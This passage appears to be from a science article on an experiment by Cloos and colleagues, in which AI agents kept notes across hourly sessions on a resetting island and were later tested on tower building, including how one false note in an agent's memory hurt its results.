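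Even so, variety sometimes narrowed. One agent spent its last fifteen hours laying out a different pattern every hour, including a star, an octagon and several constellations. Another drew figures in 25 consecutive sessions, checking its list of earlier drawings each time to choose something new. Both always had another subject to draw, but drawing it didn't necessarily require a new skill. The island's design may have contributed to this narrowing, since the island reset every hour and had only a few kinds of object.

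The agents did learn from their time there, but everything they learned was in their notes, because their model's weights never changed. Cloos and colleagues later gave each agent an hour to build as many five-block towers as possible. Eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two, compared with two of thirteen newcomers. The experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. Deleting one technique from an agent's notes cut its average from six towers to two but left its scores on the other tests unchanged.

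Experience gave no clear advantage on the test of building the tallest single tower, and two experienced agents did worse than every newcomer. The researchers traced one agent's poor results to a false note that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that the agent should throw them into position instead. The agent built taller towers after they deleted the note.
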